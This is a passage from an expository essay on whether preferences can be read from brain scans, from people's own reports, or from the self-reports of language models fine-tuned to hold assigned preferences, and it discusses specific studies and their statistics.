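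In half the trials, participants also bid for the bundle with 20 pence that the researchers had given them. The computer drew a bid at random. If the participant had bid at least as much, they paid the computer's bid and got the milkshakes. Otherwise, they paid nothing and got nothing. These rules reward honest bidding. If a bundle is worth 12 pence to someone, bidding 8 risks missing the chance to buy it for 10, and bidding 16 risks having to pay 14.

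The bids agreed with the earlier choices, since they rose from level to level and showed no trend within a level. But the signals that followed the bids were in other regions, the upper part of the striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (low in the middle of the frontal lobe), even though the people, the milkshakes and the preferences were the same. Perhaps this is because bidding involves turning a liking into a sum of money. A researcher who wants to read utility from a scan can't assume that one region will show it in every task.

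### Speed dating and crowdfunding

The milkshake study looked for signals that match known preferences. Predicting what someone will do later is harder. *The role of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in automatic formation of impression* (Ito, Yoshida and colleagues, 2020) attempted such prediction with speed dating. In the scanner, 40 young volunteers saw photographs of people they were about to meet, each for two seconds, and only had to press a button when a face appeared. After the scan they rated how attractive each person was, how much they liked the face and how much they wanted to talk to the person. An average of about six days later, they began a series of three-minute conversations with these people. At the end of each event, they picked at least half of their partners as people they would like to talk to more.

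Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much the participants liked the faces, even before anyone had asked them to judge anything. But it did not predict whom they picked. Across 2,299 pairings, its estimated effect was −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.09). Activity in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, did not predict their choices either.

The ratings modestly predicted the choices. In the model that used ratings alone, when a participant's impression score for a partner was one point above average, the chance of picking that partner rose from about 62% to 67%.

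The researchers took the location for their analysis from an earlier study, to avoid choosing one that happened to suit their data. It was about a centimetre from the spot where activity had followed the participants' impressions most closely, so they might have looked in the wrong place. But when they repeated the analysis using the whole anatomical region, brain activity still predicted nothing.

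Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, reported a seemingly opposite result. They scanned 30 people deciding whether to support 36 documentary films on Kickstarter, a website where a project is funded only if pledges reach a target. Participants saw a picture from each appeal, read a description and said yes or no. One randomly drawn decision counted for real money. Weeks later, the researchers checked which films had reached their targets.

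The researchers then trained some predictors on behaviour and others on activity in selected brain regions. The behavioural predictors used participants' ratings of the films and of their own feelings about them. Those for outcomes on the site also used participants' choices. The researchers later repeated the study with 32 other people and 36 projects.

| What the researchers predicted | Accuracy from behaviour | Accuracy from brain regions |
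|---|---|---|
| Each participant's own choices | 86.4% | 57.8% |
| Which projects reached their target | 52.9% | 59.1% |
| Which projects reached their target, second study | 55.8% | 61.1% |

In both experiments, ratings predicted participants' individual choices far better than brain activity did, and adding the brain data to the ratings didn't improve the prediction. In one experiment, the comparison somewhat favored the ratings, because participants gave them after choosing and may have adjusted them to match their choices. In the speed-dating experiment, participants gave their ratings first, and the ratings still predicted their choices better than brain activity did.

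Brain activity was a better predictor only when forecasting what thousands of strangers would do. Genevsky and colleagues explain this by dividing a decision into stages. The nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, produces an early emotional reaction, which people largely share. The medial prefrontal cortex then combines that reaction with considerations that vary more from person to person, such as risk or waiting time. Activity in both regions predicted the participants' own choices, but only activity in the accumbens forecast success on the site.

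That can't be the whole explanation, because averaging the choices of 30 people should also cancel out much of their individual variation. The participants may have differed as a group from the people who use Kickstarter. They were about 23 on average, and they were spending money the researchers had just given them. A project can also succeed because a few people love it, even if most would turn it down, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't record how strongly someone feels.

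Averaging also reduces noise in the scans. If the noise in each measurement is independent, averaging n measurements divides it by the square root of n. Averaging across 30 people therefore reduces it by a factor of about 5.5, and averaging over 24 showings of a milkshake bundle reduces it by a factor of about 4.9. The speed-dating predictor used a single two-second response to each face, and the choice it predicted came after a conversation that could change the participant's mind.

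The crowdfunding forecasts are less impressive than the headline comparison suggests. In the second study 22 of the 36 projects failed, so someone who always predicted failure would also have been right 61.1% of the time. The researchers balanced the yes and no answers when they predicted individual choices, but they don't describe doing the same for the projects.

In the first study, a predictor that used the whole brain was right about 24 of 36 projects (67%). But the type of picture also strongly predicted success. Of the 12 projects illustrated with faces, 83% succeeded, compared with 17% of the 12 that showed places and 50% of the 12 that showed text. With hindsight, predicting success for faces and failure for places, and guessing on the rest, would get about 26 right. A whole-brain predictor could have partly relied on the type of picture, since different parts of the brain respond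 to faces and places.

The evidence for the accumbens itself is better. Its activity was still associated with funding after the researchers controlled for the type of picture, and they found the association again in the second study. But the result concerns the preferences of a market, and doesn't show that accumbens activity is a better guide to what a participant wants than the participant's own judgment.

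Published results may also make brain-based prediction look more reliable than it is. Ito and colleagues believed theirs was the first study of this kind to report that brain data failed to predict behaviour, and they suggested that other failures may have gone unpublished. They contrasted their result with an earlier study, not about romance, in which activity in the same regions predicted whom people would like nine weeks later. They speculated that fear of rejection may have altered the brain responses of people preparing for a date.

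### How repeatable the measurements are

If a scan measures something stable about a person, a second scan should give a similar result. Researchers measure this with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the differences between people are exactly the same in both scans and about 0 if the differences in one scan are unrelated to those in the other. *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* (Elliott et al., 2020) combined 90 experiments with a total of 1,008 participants and found an average of about 0.4, which is usually considered poor.

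Low reliability limits how well a measure can predict anything else. In the standard statistical model, a measure with a reliability of 0.4 can't have a correlation above about 0.63 (the square root of 0.4) with anything else, however strong the true relationship is. Noise also makes the trained weights too small. In a linear predictor with one signal, a reliability of 0.4 shrinks the weight to 40% of its true size.

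But the figure of 0.4 applies to comparisons between people, and a task that is bad at those can still be good at comparing options. If a favourite snack raises everyone's signal by nearly the same amount, the difference between snacks will be repeatable even though the ranking of people is mostly noise. Low reliability therefore makes it hard to tell whether Ann likes chocolate more than Ben does, but it is less of a problem for telling whether Ann prefers chocolate to crisps.

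The results also depend on who analyses the scans. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams*, gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people who had accepted or rejected coin flips for money. The teams tested nine hypotheses, including that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rises with the size of the possible gain. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For each of five hypotheses, between 21% and 37% of the teams reported a significant effect.

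The teams' maps of brain activity were often more alike than their conclusions, so part of the disagreement came from how they separated signal from noise. Such choices also affected a result in the milkshake study. Under a stricter threshold, the midbrain result was significant when the researchers searched within 8 mm of the expected location, but not within 6 mm.

### Whether a perfect scanner would be enough

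In *The Futile Search for True Utility* (2013), the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli argues that economists should not base their theories on a measure of utility taken from the brain. He says that such measures are unreliable and that even perfect ones would not settle questions about people's welfare.

The results above give the first objection some force. Another problem is deciding which signal to call utility, since activity in several regions tracks preference and the regions change with the task. Researchers usually pick the signal that best matches choices, so choices are still the standard and the signal only approximates them. Hayden and Niv raise a similar worry about the monkeys, that nobody has a measure of value independent of preference.

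The second objection would apply even to a perfect scanner. Suppose the scanner shows that a smoker's brain assigns 9 to having a cigarette and 6 to going without. The smoker is better off with the cigarette if welfare means getting what one currently wants, but may well be better off without it if welfare means pleasure over a lifetime, or getting what one would want after careful thought. The scanner's numbers are compatible with all three accounts, and choosing between them is a question for ethics.

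Economists who favour neural evidence can reply that much of their work doesn't need a measure of welfare. Smith and colleagues use brain activity to predict choices that nobody has observed. Economists can then treat the predicted choices like any others, making their usual assumptions about welfare. Fumagalli's second objection doesn't count against this, though poor reliability still does. Even Gul and Pesendorfer, who defend mindless economics, could accept such a prediction as a forecast, since its success depends entirely on what people later choose. Fumagalli's argument also leaves open whether a scan could reveal what someone wants, as distinct from what would be good for them.

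A more ambitious reply is that researchers could use brain activity to separate factors that they can't tell apart from choices alone. In *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty*, Bucher, Yan and colleagues describe a project that extends the method of revealed preference to activity in the ventral striatum. They rely on evidence that this activity represents prediction error, the difference between the reward a person gets and the reward they expected.

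A made-up example shows why that could help. Ann and Ben each hold a lottery ticket. Ann gives the prize a utility of 10 and thinks she has a 70% chance of winning, while Ben gives it a utility of 14 and thinks he has a 50% chance. The ticket has an expected utility of 7 for both, so they would pay the same price for it if they value money in the same way. But winning gives Ann a prediction error of 10 − 7 = 3 and Ben one of 14 − 7 = 7, while losing gives both an error of 0 − 7 = −7. The gap between each person's winning and losing errors equals the utility of the prize, 10 for Ann and 14 for Ben. Dividing the size of the losing error by that gap gives the chance of winning each of them expected, 7/10 for Ann and 7/14 for Ben.

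A real scanner would measure the signal in an unknown unit, which might differ between Ann and Ben. We could still calculate the probabilities, because they are ratios, but we could only compare one person's utilities for different prizes, not utilities between people. The calculation also requires that good and bad news move the signal on the same scale, that a zero signal means no surprise, and that the signal represents surprise rather than value, which the milkshake experiment could not establish.

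## How well people report their own preferences and reasons

In the speed-dating and crowdfunding studies, people's own ratings predicted their choices better than brain scans did. Asking is also much cheaper than scanning. But psychologists have known since the 1970s that people can be confidently wrong about why they chose something. They seem better at reporting how much they care about an option's features than at naming what influenced a particular choice.

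### Misnaming the causes of a choice

The best-known evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one experiment, disguised as a consumer survey, the psychologists asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone said no when asked directly whether it had mattered.

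In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning the pair "ocean-moon" made students more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, the average frequency of the expected answers doubled from 10% to 20%. Students explained their answers by saying Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. These explanations may well have been true, but they were just as true of students who hadn't learned the word pair, so they can't explain the difference.

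People also reported influences that had no effect. Some students watched a film while a power saw was running in the hall, and 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings. Their ratings were no lower than those of students who had watched it without the noise.

Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people answer questions about their own preferences and reasons by consulting a theory about what usually causes such reactions. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may have asked himwhy people enjoy parties, then checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there. Similarly, knit and sheerness seem like more plausible reasons for preferring a pair of stockings than its position on a table.

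If so, people should be accurate about their reasons only when common sense is accurate, and onlookers should do just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to judge a job applicant from her file. They varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during her interview. They measured each fact's true effect by comparing the judgments of women who had read it with those of women who hadn't. The women then said how much each fact had influenced them, and onlookers who had not seen the file guessed how much it would.

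| Judgment of the applicant | Correlation of women's reports with true effects | Correlation of women's reports with onlookers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The women accurately reported what had influenced their judgments of intelligence, but the onlookers' guesses were accurate too, with a correlation of 0.98 with the true effects. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than what an onlooker could say.

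These experiments have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would have sounded silly. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that the data don't hold up once one allows for participants picking up on what the experimenter expects. They also call the comparison with onlookers confounded. That comparison can't rule out introspection, because two people can give the same answer even if one looked inward and the other guessed. The correlations in the table come from group averages for only five facts, so they reveal little about any one woman.

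### Defending a choice one did not make

The stocking experiment has a similar limit. It shows that position influenced the group, but any one shopper who took the right-hand pair might have taken it anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving reasons that couldn't be true.

Researchers showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The participant pointed to one, and the experimenter slid the photograph across the table. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other face instead. The participant then picked it up and explained the choice.

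Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 switches as they happened. The total was at most 26% when it included switches they claimed afterwards to have noticed. Participants with unlimited time to look noticed more than those who had two or five seconds, but even when the two faces were quite different, they noticed no more than 27% of the switches as they happened.

Independent raters found that people defended the wrong face with as much feeling, detail and confidence as they defended faces they had really chosen. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde, so those features can't have been the reason for their choice. Others described the face they had originally picked, for instance saying they liked the smile of a woman who looked solemn, so some trace of the real choice remained.

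Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness, and it occurs with food and drink as well as faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, had people choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly swapped the contents of the containers and asked them to sample their choice again. People detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

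The experiments show that people can invent a reason without realising it and that a listener can't easily tell, but they don't show that people usually invent their reasons. Most people have no cause to suspect that someone has swapped what they are holding, and the researchers say that most participants would have caught the switches if they had been told to look for them. The preferences were probably also weak, since the photographs in each pair were roughly matched for attractiveness. *People confabulate with high confidence* links invented explanations to decisions that rest on weak internal evidence. People may keep track of a strong preference more easily than a slight one between two strangers' faces.

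### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Giving reasons may be difficult, but saying which of two things one prefers seems simple. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed that the answer can depend on how one asks. In one experiment, participants considered gambles for points that the researchers later exchanged for money. Two of the gambles were:

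- a long shot, with an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points and a 25/36 chance of losing 150
- a safe bet, with a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points and a 1/36 chance of losing 100

On average, they pay almost the same:

long shot: 11/36 × 1,600 − 25/36 × 150 ≈ 385

safe bet: 35/36 × 400 − 1/36 × 100 ≈ 386

One student chose the safe bet over the long shot all three times the researchers offered him the pair. They also asked him three times for the lowest price at which he would sell each gamble. He always asked 400 points for the safe bet, but he asked 500, 650 and 550 for the long shot. The rules rewarded honest prices, much as they did in the milkshake auction.

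An honest selling price is the number of points that the seller likes exactly as much as the gamble. If the student prefers more points to fewer, his final prices imply that

u(long shot) = u(550) > u(400) = u(safe bet)

But his choices imply that u(safe bet) > u(long shot). No utility function satisfies both, whatever his attitude to risk. He could also lose points without playing either gamble. Suppose he would buy the long shot at the same price he asks when selling it. Someone could sell him the long shot for 550 points, trade him the safe bet for it, since he prefers the safe bet, and then buy the safe bet from him for 400. He would be 150 points poorer and own neither gamble, and the seller could repeat the trades.

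Such reversals were common. In an earlier experiment with imaginary bets, 173 students chose from similar pairs and set prices about an hour later. After choosing the safe bet, they priced the long shot higher 83% of the time, but after choosing the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time. Carelessness wouldn't produce such a lopsided pattern. With real money at stake, 11 of 14 participants reversed at least once. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same behaviour among patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

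Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use different methods to price gambles and to choose between them. A price is an amount of points, so people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards. They start at 1,600 for the long shot and don't go down far enough, while for the safe bet they start at 400 and hardly need to adjust. When choosing, they can compare the two gambles feature by feature, and the safe bet's much better odds stand out. One student said he hadn't been thinking about the odds when he set his price.

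On this account, the student who asked for 550 points may not have had a number for each gamble in mind before he was asked. He constructed an answer in a way that depended on the question. A self-report can't accurately describe a preference that doesn't exist until the question creates it. Utilities fitted to behaviour have the same problem, because those fitted to his choices would disagree with those fitted to his prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic therefore advise being suspicious of utility functions inferred from either.

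A less drastic interpretation is that people have settled preferences but are bad at turning them into prices. When researchers pointed out the inconsistency to 11 participants in interviews, six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after seeing how they could lose points through a cycle of trades, and two refused. Those who changed may have been correcting a mistake or giving in to an increasingly insistent interviewer. Reversals also don't always occur. For example, people's bids for milkshakes agreed with their earlier choices, perhaps because a milkshake has no prize money to use as a starting point for a bid.

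### Comparing reported weights with fitted ones

Most everyday choices are between options with several attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen and surroundings. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people know how much weight they give each attribute.

In a simple model, every home scores between 0 and 1 on each attribute, and its value to a person is the sum of each score multiplied by the weight that person gives the attribute. Suppose Ann gives size a weight of 0.6 and the kitchen 0.4. A home with the top score for size and the worst kitchen is worth 0.6 to her. A home that scores 0.5 for size and has the best kitchen is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.7, so she chooses it. If Ben's weights are 0.8 and 0.3, the same homes are worth 0.8 and 0.7 to him, and he chooses the larger one. Each choice rules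 out some combinations of weights, and after many choices a computer can find the weights that fit best.

In the experiments, each participant made 100 choices between two homes or two films, described in a table of nine attributes. Participants then rated how much they had cared about each attribute. The researchers calculated the correlation between each person's reported and fitted weights, which is 1 when the reports rise in a straight line with the fitted weights. If someone's fitted weights for size, kitchen and quiet were 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, reports of 90, 50 and 10 on a 100-point scale would give a correlation of 1. Swapping the first two reports would lower it to 0.5.

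The average correlation was 0.80 in the first experiment with homes, 0.86 in a second one, and 0.57 with films. When the researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, their average guess was 0.44. Only three guessed 0.80 or higher.

The task was easy for about half of the participants choosing homes, because they relied on a single attribute and only had to remember which one. Without such participants, the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films.

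People were less accurate about the method they had used to turn weights into a choice. They could have weighed every attribute or used a shortcut, such as giving equal weight to every attribute they cared about. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified their combination of methods, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

Accuracy also varied from person to person, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Questionnaires about how introspective people think they are didn't predict their accuracy. In the face experiment, too, 84% of those who had missed every switch believed they would notice one. So people's confidence in their self-knowledge is a poor guide to how far to trust their reports.

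The weights were inferred from choices, like other fitted utilities, so they are an imperfect ground truth. An accurate report can look wrong if the model misdescribes how someone chose or is fitted to too few choices. Farber (2026), a student thesis on food choice, had 471 people make 27 choices between foods with nine attributes and then rank the attributes. The top-ranked attribute matched the one that best explained the person's choices for only 12.9% of participants, when guessing would give about 11%. That contradicts the results for homes, but Morris and colleagues found in simulations that they needed about 100 choices per person to measure the weights accurately. Farber's participants may have misjudged themselves, or 27 choices may have been too few to tell.

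### Knowing what one wants without knowing why one chose

The shoppers and the people choosing homes were answering different questions. Nisbett and Wilson asked what had caused one choice, and no shopper had reason to consider the actual cause. Morris and colleagues asked about a pattern across 100 choices and listed all the attributes that could matter. They had also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing.

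The weights are more useful than the causes for reading a utility function. Someone who knows Ann's weights can work out which of any two homes she prefers, so the weights amount to a utility function for homes. The effect of position wouldn't belong in a utility function for stockings. The four pairs were identical, and presumably nobody wanted a pair because it had been on the right. A shopper who failed to mention position misdescribed the cause of her choice but not what she wanted. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related argument that the stocking experiment tests whether people know the causes of their decision process, not whether they can introspect on the process.

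The distinction has limits. In the gambling experiments, people gave conflicting answers about what they preferred, even though no one asked them to explain their choices. The weights people use when reading a table of attributes may also differ from the ones they use when walking through a house. Morris and colleagues also expect reports to be less accurate in social choices, where people may have biases they would rather not notice or admit.

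A self-report is faithful if it matches the preferences that the agent's choices show, but it is grounded only if the internal state that drives those choices also causes the report. Ann's report would be faithful but not grounded if she merely inferred her weights from her past choices, as an onlooker could.

Morris and colleagues therefore ran a version of Nisbett and Wilson's comparison. They showed each onlooker all of one participant's choices and paid the onlookers according to how accurately they named that participant's weights. The onlookers' average correlation with the fitted weights was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the 0.80 and 0.57 that the participants achieved without being paid for accuracy. This was a harder test for the participants than Nisbett and Bellows's, because the onlookers in that earlier study read only a one-line description of each fact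 and saw nobody's judgments.

The participants' advantage suggests that their reports were at least partly grounded. But they might have known things about themselves that the onlookers didn't, such as which homes they had chosen before. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference. People with more experience of choosing homes or films weren't more accurate, and onlookers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they were judging.

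An intervention would give better evidence. Morris and colleagues suggest using subtle visual cues to change how people weigh the attributes, in a way they wouldn't expect, and then checking whether their reports change to match. Researchers have since adapted the method of comparing reported and fitted weights to language models, which they can train to have chosen weights.

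## Language models that report preferences they were trained to have

Language models are neural networks trained to predict text, like the ones behind chatbots. Unlike with people, researchers can give a model a preference and then check whether it reports that preference accurately. They do this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples that change what it chooses. Some models report such preferences quite accurately, and there is some evidence that their reports are grounded. It is more doubtful whether they introspect.

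### Choosing a washing machine for Gregor Samsa

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed in the same five attributes, and a random draw gave each attribute a weight between −100 and +100. A character's utility for an option x is

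U(x) = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + p₃ × s₃ + p₄ × s₄ + p₅ × s₅

where each p is a weight and each s is the option's score on that attribute:

s = (value − lowest possible value) ÷ (highest possible value − lowest possible value)

The scores run from 0 to 1, so that dollars and decibels count on the same scale. In a follow-up experiment by Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, one of the characters is Gregor Samsa, who chooses between washing machines. With made-up weights and machines, one of his choices looks like this:

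| Attribute (range) | Weight | Machine A | Machine B | Adds to A | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (40–80 decibels) | +100 | 70 | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| Price ($300–$1,300) | −60 | $800 | $600 | −30 | −18 |
| Capacity (5–10 kg) | +40 | 7 kg | 9 kg | 16 | 32 |
| Cycle time (30–130 minutes) | −20 | 80 | 60 | −10 | −6 |
| Warranty (0–10 years) | +10 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Utility | | | | 56 | 35 |

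Gregor chooses machine A. Most shoppers would choose B, which is quieter, cheaper, larger and faster, but this Gregor loves noise. The weights are random, so a character is as likely to want a loud machine as a quiet one, and common sense doesn't help predict which. Six more decibels add 15 to his utility and a $250 increase in price subtracts 15, so he would pay up to $250 more for the extra noise.

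The models learned to imitate 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all, without being given the weights behind them. Plunkett and colleagues then had each model make 50 new choices for each character and used logistic regression to find the weights that best explained them. These fitted weights show what the model had learned, which may differ from what the researchers tried to teach it.

Finally, the researchers showed the model two options and asked how heavily it was weighing each attribute, without letting it state a choice. They did this ten times for each character and averaged the answers. Every choice and every report took place in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't infer the weights from its past choices, as an onlooker would.

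### How accurate the reports were

Plunkett and colleagues measured accuracy with correlations, as in the experiments on homes and films.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights with the hidden weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights with fitted weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Untrained model's reports with the trained model's fitted weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reported weights with fitted weights, after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

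The models had learned the preferences well and could report them moderately well. The untrained models, which had only common-sense preferences to report, scored close to zero. They served as a control because fine-tuning might have left some of those preferences in place, and a trained model could then have scored points by reporting them.

For the last row, the researchers fine-tuned the models again, this time on correct reports of the hidden weights for half the characters. They tested the models on the other half, then swapped the halves. The models therefore can't have memorised the answers, though they may have got better at turning what they had learned into numbers. Their final accuracy was close to the 0.80 that people achieved for homes without any such training.

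The training also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had trained. The model had to imagine, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. The correlation between reported and fitted weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This suggests that the training generalises, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge. Common sense about Jean Valjean could shape both the choices and the reports, and an untrained model can't serve as a control because it already had these preferences.

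### Accurate choices before accurate reports

OpenAI does not publish the inner workings of GPT-4o, so outsiders cannot check how it produces its reports. Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of models that anyone can download and examine. They used five sizes, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They left the original parameters unchanged and trained an adapter, a set of small matrices that modify the network's calculations.

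They tracked decision performance and faithfulness, both averaged over characters. Decision performance is the correlation between the fitted weights and the hidden ones, which measures whether the model chooses as it was taught. Faithfulness is the correlation between the fitted weights and the reported ones, so a model that learned the wrong preference can still be faithful if it reports that preference accurately. The researchers fitted each character's weights to only 16 choices, but they recorded the probability the model gave to each option, which distinguishes a 98% preference for A from a 52% one.

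Correlation is a lenient standard here because adding a constant to all five reports doesn't change it. Suppose the model reported Gregor's weights as 100, 20, 70, 40 and 55. Each is half the true weight plus 50, so the correlation is a perfect 1. But all the reported weights are positive, so anyone who believed them would wrongly think that Gregor likes high prices and long cycles.

Models of all five sizes reached a decision performance of about 0.9, but they differed greatly in faithfulness. Before any fine-tuning, all but the smallest were more faithful than chance, presumably because they used common sense both to choose and to report. Fine-tuning replaced the common-sense preferences with random ones, and in this comparison only the largest model began to recover its earlier faithfulness. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with clearly negative faithfulness. A model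 whose reports were unrelated to its preferences would score around zero, so these reports were systematically wrong, and Atkinson and colleagues can't yet explain why.

They then tuned the training of the largest model and saved checkpoints along the way. Between checkpoints 1,000 and 3,000, its decision performance rose from 0.82 to 0.92, while its faithfulness rose from about 0.25 to 0.83. The training consisted entirely of choices, so the model learned to report its preferences without any examples of reports.

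This shows that accurate reporting can emerge from training on choices, but not that it usually does. The researchers tried 15 combinations of training settings and kept the one with the best combined decision performance and faithfulness. They also tried 15 combinations on two sizes of Gemma-4, another family of models. Only runs of the larger model, which has 31 billion parameters, reached high faithfulness. In each run, faithfulness either rose along with decision performance, with no delay, or stayed low.

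The delay also largely disappeared in Qwen3 when the researchers let the model write out its reasoning before answering, with comparatively faithful reports even early in training. One possibility is that the model can work through some sample choices in writing and infer its weights from them, as an outside observer would. But this was a single run, and Atkinson and colleagues don't analyse what the model wrote.

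### Where the preferences are stored

A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, and the largest Qwen3 model has 64. To find which layers held the preferences, Atkinson and colleagues deleted the adapter's changes one layer at a time, starting from the first layer in one test and the last in another, and noted when the model's choices and reports stopped matching the hidden weights. In the faithful checkpoint, they stopped matching five or six layers earlier than in the unfaithful one. The information about preferences had apparently moved to earlier layers during training.

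Their suggested explanation is that the model could already put things into words before fine-tuning, using machinery that presumably works at a certain depth. Preference information stored beyond that depth could still influence the final choice between A and B, but it would arrive too late to be used in a report.

If that is right, forcing a model to store preferences in its early layers should make its reports more faithful. The researchers tested this on the Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters and 40 layers, which reported poorly when they trained all its layers. Its reports were much more faithful when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. To check whether this was just because they had trained fewer parameters, they also trained only later layers, and faithfulness was around zero or negative.

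This is better evidence than the deletions, because the researchers changed where the preferences could be stored and the reports improved as predicted. The faithful Gemma-4 model also held its preferences in earlier layers. But nobody has identified the mechanism that puts preferences into words, and Atkinson and colleagues don't know why the information moves forward when training doesn't reward reports.

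### Comparing the parts used for choosing and for reporting

When researchers know what a model chooses, they can easily measure how faithful its reports are. It is harder to tell whether those reports are also grounded in the internal state that drives its choices. Atkinson and colleagues reasoned that a model with grounded reports should use many of the same parts to report its preferences as it does to make choices.

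The researchers built 32 pairs of models to test this. Both models in a pair learned one new character's preferences from the same data, each through a small adapter. One adapter was added to the faithful checkpoint and the other to the unfaithful one. The researchers kept only pairs in which both models chose well (at least 0.9) and one had a faithfulness above 0.9 and the other below 0.3.

For each model they turned the extra adapter up from off to fully on in seven steps. At each step they estimated how much each component contributed to the change in the model's answer. This method, attribution patching, gives every component one score for choosing and another for reporting. Atkinson and colleagues then compared the two lists of scores using cosine similarity, which multiplies the lists item by item, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the lists. (The length is the square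 root of the sum of the squared scores.)

Take a toy adapter with three components whose scores for choosing are 3, 4 and 0. If their scores for reporting are 4, 3 and 0, the similarity is

(3 × 4 + 4 × 3 + 0 × 0) ÷ (5 × 5) = 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96

If the scores for reporting are 0, 0 and 5, the two tasks rely on entirely different components and the similarity is 0.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). When the researchers dropped the selection rules and picked ten pairs at random, the difference was still 0.21, so the selection doesn't explain it. The layers also fit the earlier findings. The components that mattered most for reporting were in layer 38 in both groups. Those that mattered most for choosing were also in layer 38 in the faithful models, but in layer 49 in the unfaithful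 ones.

These scores only estimate what each component does, so the researchers checked them with an intervention. They ranked an adapter's matrices by their scores on one task, switched on only the highest-ranked ones, and measured how much of the adapter's full effect on the other task this restored. To recover a given share of the effect, faithful models needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many matrices as unfaithful ones. Even matrices chosen at random recovered more of the effect in faithful models.

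The intervention shows that the same matrices affect both tasks, but it switches whole matrices on and off. A more specific test would change Gregor's weight for noise inside the network, for example from +100 to +50, and check whether his choices and the report both changed to match.

The similarity score isn't a reliable test of whether a single model is faithful, because the two groups' scores overlap. The standard deviation was 0.26 among the faithful models and 0.10 among the unfaithful ones. A faithful model one standard deviation below its group's average therefore scores 0.34 − 0.26 = 0.08, which is the average for unfaithful models. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one faithful model in six would score lower than that. Atkinson and colleagues conclude that a high score is good evidence of faithfulness but that a low score is not strong evidence against it. They suggest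 that some low-scoring models may be "correct confabulators", which report their preferences accurately through a process unrelated to how they choose.

The comparison also confounds faithfulness with length of training, because every faithful model was built on the later checkpoint and every unfaithful one on the earlier checkpoint. Longer training might make a network share more parts between tasks regardless of faithfulness. In an appendix, the researchers avoided this problem by looking only at the unfaithful checkpoint, which was more faithful about some of its 100 characters than about others. Across those characters, the similarity score correlated with faithfulness at only 0.197 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.375), which accounts for about 4% of the variation. They describe this as a sign of life rather than a finding in its own right.

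### Privileged access

Introspection is usually supposed to give someone access to their own states that onlookers don't have, which researchers call privileged access. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran an influential early test of this in language models in *Looking Inward*. They fine-tuned models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second letter. If a model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", for example, the correct prediction would be "u". They then fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first. If self-prediction relied only on patterns in the training data, the second model should have predicted the first model's answers just as well as the first model did.

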